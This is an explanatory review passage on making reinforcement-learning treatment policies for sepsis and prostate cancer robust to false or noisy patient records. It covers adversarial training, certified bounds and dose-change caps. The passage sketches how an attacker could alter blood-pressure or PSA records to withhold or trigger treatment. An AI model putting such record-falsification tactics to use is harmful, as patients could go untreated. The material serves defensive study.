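Input checks will let some false values through, so researchers have also tried to make policies less sensitive to them. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds an adversary, ν, to the usual components. When the patient's true state is s, the policy receives ν(s), which the adversary chooses from a set B(s) of permitted observations. The patient still responds to treatment according to the true state.

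The aim is to find the policy that does best when the adversary does its worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\; E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \quad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t)$$

In the experiments, B(s) contained every observation whose values were all within ε of the true ones.

In an older framework, the robust Markov decision process, the policy instead receives the true state, and the worst case concerns how the patient responds to treatment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* notes that researchers use "robust reinforcement learning" for both settings. A policy that is robust to unusual responses to treatment may not be robust to false records.

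Making a policy robust to altered inputs can cause it to treat patients who don't need treatment. Suppose a policy starts norepinephrine whenever the recorded blood pressure is below 65 mm Hg, and an attacker can change the record by up to 3 mm Hg. The attacker can record 66 for a patient at 63, who then goes untreated. Raising the threshold to 68 ensures that everyone below 65 gets the drug. But patients between 65 and 68 now get it too, even without an attack, and the attacker can cause a patient at 70 to receive it by recording 67. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

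Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state under the strongest adversary, because protecting patients in one condition can mean doing worse for patients in another. They also proved a limit on the damage:

$$\text{largest loss in value} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D$$

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and D, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the most that a permitted change to the observation can shift the policy's action probabilities.

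This limit is too loose to reassure a hospital. With a γ of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for survival, D is multiplied by about 19,800. Even if an attacker could shift the probabilities by only 0.01, the limit on the loss would be 198, while the largest possible loss is 1. The result is more useful as a reason to keep D small during training.

For a deep Q-network, Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to training:

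$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\; Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*),\; -c\right\}$$

Here a* is the action the network prefers for the true observation, ŝ is an altered observation and c is a small positive number. The penalty stops falling once a* scores at least c higher than every other action for every permitted ŝ. In effect, training widens the gap between the best two treatments across the altered records an attacker could produce.

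The method worked well in Atari games when the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level. The table compares it with ordinary training and with a simpler form of adversarial training, which attacks half the frames.

| Training method | Pong, no attack | Pong, attacked | Bank Heist, no attack | Bank Heist, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | −21 | 1,308 | 56 |
| Half the frames attacked | 10 | −21 | 1,126 | 9 |
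| Penalty, with PGD | 21 | 21 | 1,245 | 1,006 |

The simpler method lowered scores in both games when there was no attack, and it didn't protect against attacks. It also failed on simulated robots. Attacking a hopping robot during half of its training steps cut its reward without an attack from 3,168 to 174, and attacking it during all of them cut the reward to 6. Adversarial training also harmed the ordinary performance of Jin and colleagues' surgical robot.

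### The cost in ordinary performance

Later methods train against a stronger adversary that plans for long-term damage instead of attacking each observation separately. They usually train an attacker, retrain the policy against it and repeat, which roughly doubles the number of training steps. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoided this by using the policy's value estimates to find the most harmful observations.

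The table compares the rewards for one version of their method with those for SAC, the ordinary algorithm they built on, on four simulated robots. "Worst attack" is the lowest average reward under any attack they tried.

| Robot | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | −51 | 6,027 | 4,647 |
| Hopper | 3,199 | 2,979 | 3,297 | 3,212 |
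| Walker2d | 5,866 | 337 | 5,901 | 3,442 |
| Ant | 6,583 | −1,953 | 6,332 | 1,487 |

Robust training lowered ordinary reward by 45% on HalfCheetah but not at all on Hopper or Walker2d. Judged by average reward alone, it would be worthwhile on HalfCheetah only if more than half of the runs were under attack, and on Ant only if more than about 7% were.

A hospital would expect attacks to be rare, so if robust training made treatment even slightly worse for every patient, the harm could outweigh the protection. A loss of a few per cent would also be hard to detect, because a sepsis policy's baseline performance is itself an uncertain estimate. Robust training would be easier to justify if it also protected against common errors, such as faulty sensors and mistyped values.

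### Certified bounds

A policy that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. Certification avoids this problem by proving a limit on the harm that any change within the attacker's budget can do. It can be much stricter than testing. The PGD-trained network that lost no points in Pong had an action certification rate of zero, meaning that Zhang and colleagues couldn't prove that even one of its actions would stay the same under attack.

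Some certificates guarantee that a single recommended dose will stay the same for any record within, say, 1 mm Hg of the current one. Developers can calculate them from the policy alone, without a model of the patient. For the AI Clinician, the inequality for cluster boundaries already provides such a certificate. Developers can apply it to every cluster with a different recommendation to find a budget below which the dose can't change. A hospital could show a warning whenever that budget was very small. The certificate would not show that the dose was right or that the original record was accurate.

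Other certificates give a lower bound on the total reward. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, used a technique called smoothing, which deliberately adds random noise to the policy's input. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the policy receives almost the same range of inputs with or without the attack. For noise with a standard deviation of σ and a change of size ε, the two ranges differ by at most

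$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a policy with noise of 5 mm Hg added to its blood pressure input would save 90% of patients. If an attacker alters one reading, the guaranteed survival rate is 90% minus the difference between the two ranges.

| Attacker's change | Difference between the ranges | Guaranteed survival |
|---|---|---|
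| 1 mm Hg | 8% | 82% |
| 5 mm Hg | 38% | 52% |
| 10 mm Hg | 68% | 22% |

More noise would improve the guarantee for a given change to the input, but would worsen the policy's advice on unaltered inputs. Results under attack could be much better than guaranteed, because the calculation assumes that every change to the input does the greatest possible harm.

Li and colleagues found that policies trained to avoid risky outcomes generally had higher lower bounds on performance, especially for large attack budgets, although too much caution reversed the gain. In their machine maintenance problem, a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading is less likely to change its decision, but a very cautious one wastes money on needless repairs. Starting norepinephrine at a blood pressure threshold of 68 instead of 65 mm Hg involves a similar trade-off.

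The bounds assume that the attacker alters only the first observation, but someone with access to a hospital record could falsify the observations at every time step. Calculating them also requires many trial runs of the policy. For sepsis, those runs would have to take place in a simulator, so the guarantee would apply to simulated patients. The experiments covered two standard control tasks and the maintenance problem, none of them medical.

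### Why offline medical data make robust training harder

Nakanishi and colleagues trained policies for a million steps on HalfCheetah, a simulated task where mistakes harm no one. The AI Clinician's training set has only about 190,000 time steps, and researchers can't add to it by trying bad treatments on patients. Their study explicitly excludes offline learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset like the AI Clinician's.

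A developer could still do some parts of robust training, such as altering stored records slightly and penalising the policy for changing its dose. But they would struggle to know which dose changes would hurt the patient. Training against the worst case depends on estimates of the effects of bad treatments, and the records contain little evidence about these because doctors rarely gave them.

Offline RL also tends to overrate treatments that are rare in the data. A policy trained in a game soon tries any action it overrates and learns from the poor result. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) explains that an offline policy gets no such correction, and the error spreads to its estimates for earlier decisions. Developers therefore often keep the policy close to what clinicians did.

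Wanjari reduced the reward for unusual combinations of patient state and treatment, based on how far each was from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The most typical 30% of combinations kept their full reward, and the others lost more the further they were from their neighbours. On MIMIC-III sepsis records, the policy trained with this penalty matched clinicians' choices in the final steps of treatment 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the same algorithm without the penalty. Over all steps, it matched them less often, at 64% compared with 69%.

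A policy like this is less likely to recommend a bizarre dose, but a false record can still mislead it. Suppose an attacker changes the man's pressure from 58 to 68 mm Hg. The records contain many patients at 68 who received no norepinephrine, and most of them probably didn't need it. The policy may therefore withhold the drug from this man, who does need it. The training penalty can't prevent this, because clinicians usually withheld the drug from patients with similar records. Wanjari reports how often the policy agreed with clinicians, which can't reveal this weakness.

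### Random errors in a prostate cancer simulator

Xie and colleagues give the most detailed medical example of training a policy to cope with wrong measurements. They studied adaptive therapy for advanced prostate cancer, in which doctors pause a drug before it has killed all the cells sensitive to it. The surviving sensitive cells compete with drug-resistant ones and slow their growth.

Under the existing rule, called AT50, doctors pause the drug abiraterone when PSA falls below half its pretreatment level and restart it when PSA returns to the full pretreatment level. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, the median time before the cancer progressed was more than twice as long as in a separate group on continuous treatment.

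The simulator has one equation for sensitive cells, S, and one for resistant cells, R. The equation for resistant cells is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = r_R R\left(1 - \frac{\alpha S + R}{\kappa}\right)$$

where r_R is their growth rate and κ is the number of cells the body can support. The researchers set α to 6, so each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones as much as six resistant cells would. Abiraterone acts only on the sensitive cells, by cutting the number the body can support by 95%.

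Every 28 days, the policy chooses whether to give the drug. It can use all past PSA results and treatments, and earns a reward of 1 for each month before the tumour reaches 120% of its original size. A safety rule requires treatment whenever the recorded PSA is at or above its original value.

Xie and colleagues then added a random error of up to about 20% to each PSA result. The table gives the average number of months without progression for 1,000 simulated patients.

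| Treatment | Exact PSA | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 15.81 | 15.81 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 |
| Policy trained on exact PSA | 50.35 | 32.96 |
| Policy trained with random errors | 45.94 | 44.49 |

With exact PSA, the learned policy gained almost 21 months over AT50 while giving the drug about as often, in roughly 30% of months. Random errors in PSA removed more than 17 months of the policy's benefit and nearly all of AT50's. Training the policy with such errors reduced its benefit by 4.4 months when PSA was exact but increased it by 11.5 months when PSA had errors.

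The errors also raised the share of patients whose cancer progressed more than three months sooner under the first learned policy than under continuous treatment, from 0.2% to 14.4%. The share was 2.0% for the policy trained with errors.

These results probably overstate the harm from ordinary laboratory variation. Xie and colleagues chose errors of up to 20% because of the 19% figure for two consecutive results, but that figure describes the difference between them. If it uses the customary 95% confidence level, it implies a standard deviation of about 7% for a single result, while the simulated errors have one of about 11.5%. The patients in the AT50 trial also seem to have benefited even though their PSA results must have contained normal errors, but 17 patients without a randomised comparison are weak evidence. Larger errors are still possible because PSA can misrepresent the size of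 a tumour even when the laboratory measures it perfectly.

### Why coping with random errors isn't enough

The simulated PSA errors were independent from one visit to the next, so a policy that uses several results can partly average them out, but an attacker would choose errors that don't cancel out.

Suppose a patient on a treatment break has a tumour at 99% of its original size, growing by 5% a month. After four months it passes 120%, which the study counts as progression. An attacker can keep the recorded value at 99% throughout by lowering each PSA result by a little more than the last, always by less than 20%, so AT50 would never restart the drug. Random errors of the same maximum size would hide the growth at all of the first three visits only about 2% of the time.

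The safety rule that forces treatment to restart wouldn't protect against a falsified prostate-specific antigen (PSA) reading, because it relies on that same reading. Xie and colleagues note that even a random error can delay the restart until after the cancer has progressed. A safety rule needs a measurement that the attacker can't alter in the same way, such as an occasional scan from a separate system.

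The policy trained with random errors might resist a deliberate attack better than the original one, but the study didn't test this. Its only adversary changed how the disease behaved, by altering how fast the cells grew and how strongly they competed. Training against that adversary lowered the policy's result by 1.6 months under normal conditions. It also helped somewhat with random PSA errors, raising the result from 32.96 to 38.65 months.

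Wang's Atari policies withstood random noise but not deliberate attacks. The prostate policy was much more sensitive to random errors, probably because it relies on a single measurement instead of thousands of pixels. The sensitivity of a sepsis policy with 48 inputs may be in between. Random errors are worth testing because they happen every day, but doing well on that test doesn't rule out a successful attack.

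The prostate simulator resembles Ernst and colleagues' HIV simulator, since in both a policy switches drugs on and off for patients modeled by a few equations. Researchers could quite easily run the same comparison on the HIV simulator, with deliberate errors as well as random ones.

### Limits on sudden dose changes

The last defence applies after the policy has chosen a treatment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop a policy from changing the vasopressor dose too abruptly. The body clears norepinephrine, a vasopressor, within minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sudden increase can raise blood pressure too far or disturb the heart's rhythm.

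They trained a policy much like Raghu and colleagues' and looked for the largest possible jump in dose between two time steps, from no vasopressor to the median dose in the highest level (0.786 µg/kg/min), or the reverse. They then gave the policy the recent change in dose as an extra input and added a training penalty for any jump of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
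|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the largest jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Time steps with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy made far fewer extreme jumps, though still three times as many as clinicians made. Its estimated value fell by about a quarter. Some of that drop may not be real, since off-policy evaluation can overestimate the value of unusual treatments.

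The penalty misses some large dose increases. Going from 0.04 µg/kg/min, the median dose in the lowest vasopressor level, to 0.786 is an increase of 0.746, just under the limit. A policy could therefore give a tiny dose in one step and almost the maximum in the next without any penalty. The penalty also depends on which dose has the highest score, which doesn't change smoothly as the network learns. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra input rather than the penalty.

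A fixed cap on the system's output would prevent large jumps whatever the input data contained, whereas a penalty during training only discourages them. If the cap allowed a change of 0.1 µg/kg/min per time step, an attacker who wanted the man to receive 0.5 would have to falsify his data for five steps in a row, or 20 hours, which would give staff several chances to notice. The cap would need the true current dose, ideally from the infusion pump, because a false entry in the record could make a large jump look small. It would also need an override for patients who suddenly deteriorate and need a large increase.

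A cap on treatment changes can't prevent harm that comes from leaving treatment as it is. If the man is receiving no norepinephrine and a false pressure of 68 mm Hg leads the policy to recommend none, the cap doesn't apply because the dose hasn't changed. In HIV care, if a false "undetectable" viral load leads the policy to keep the current drugs, a limit on switching drugs would only make the error last longer.

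Jia and colleagues tested their method on the records of 2,160 sepsis patients, which makes their study more directly relevant than the robot experiments. But they did not alter the records, so they showed that the policy behaves more smoothly on ordinary data without testing how it would respond to false data.
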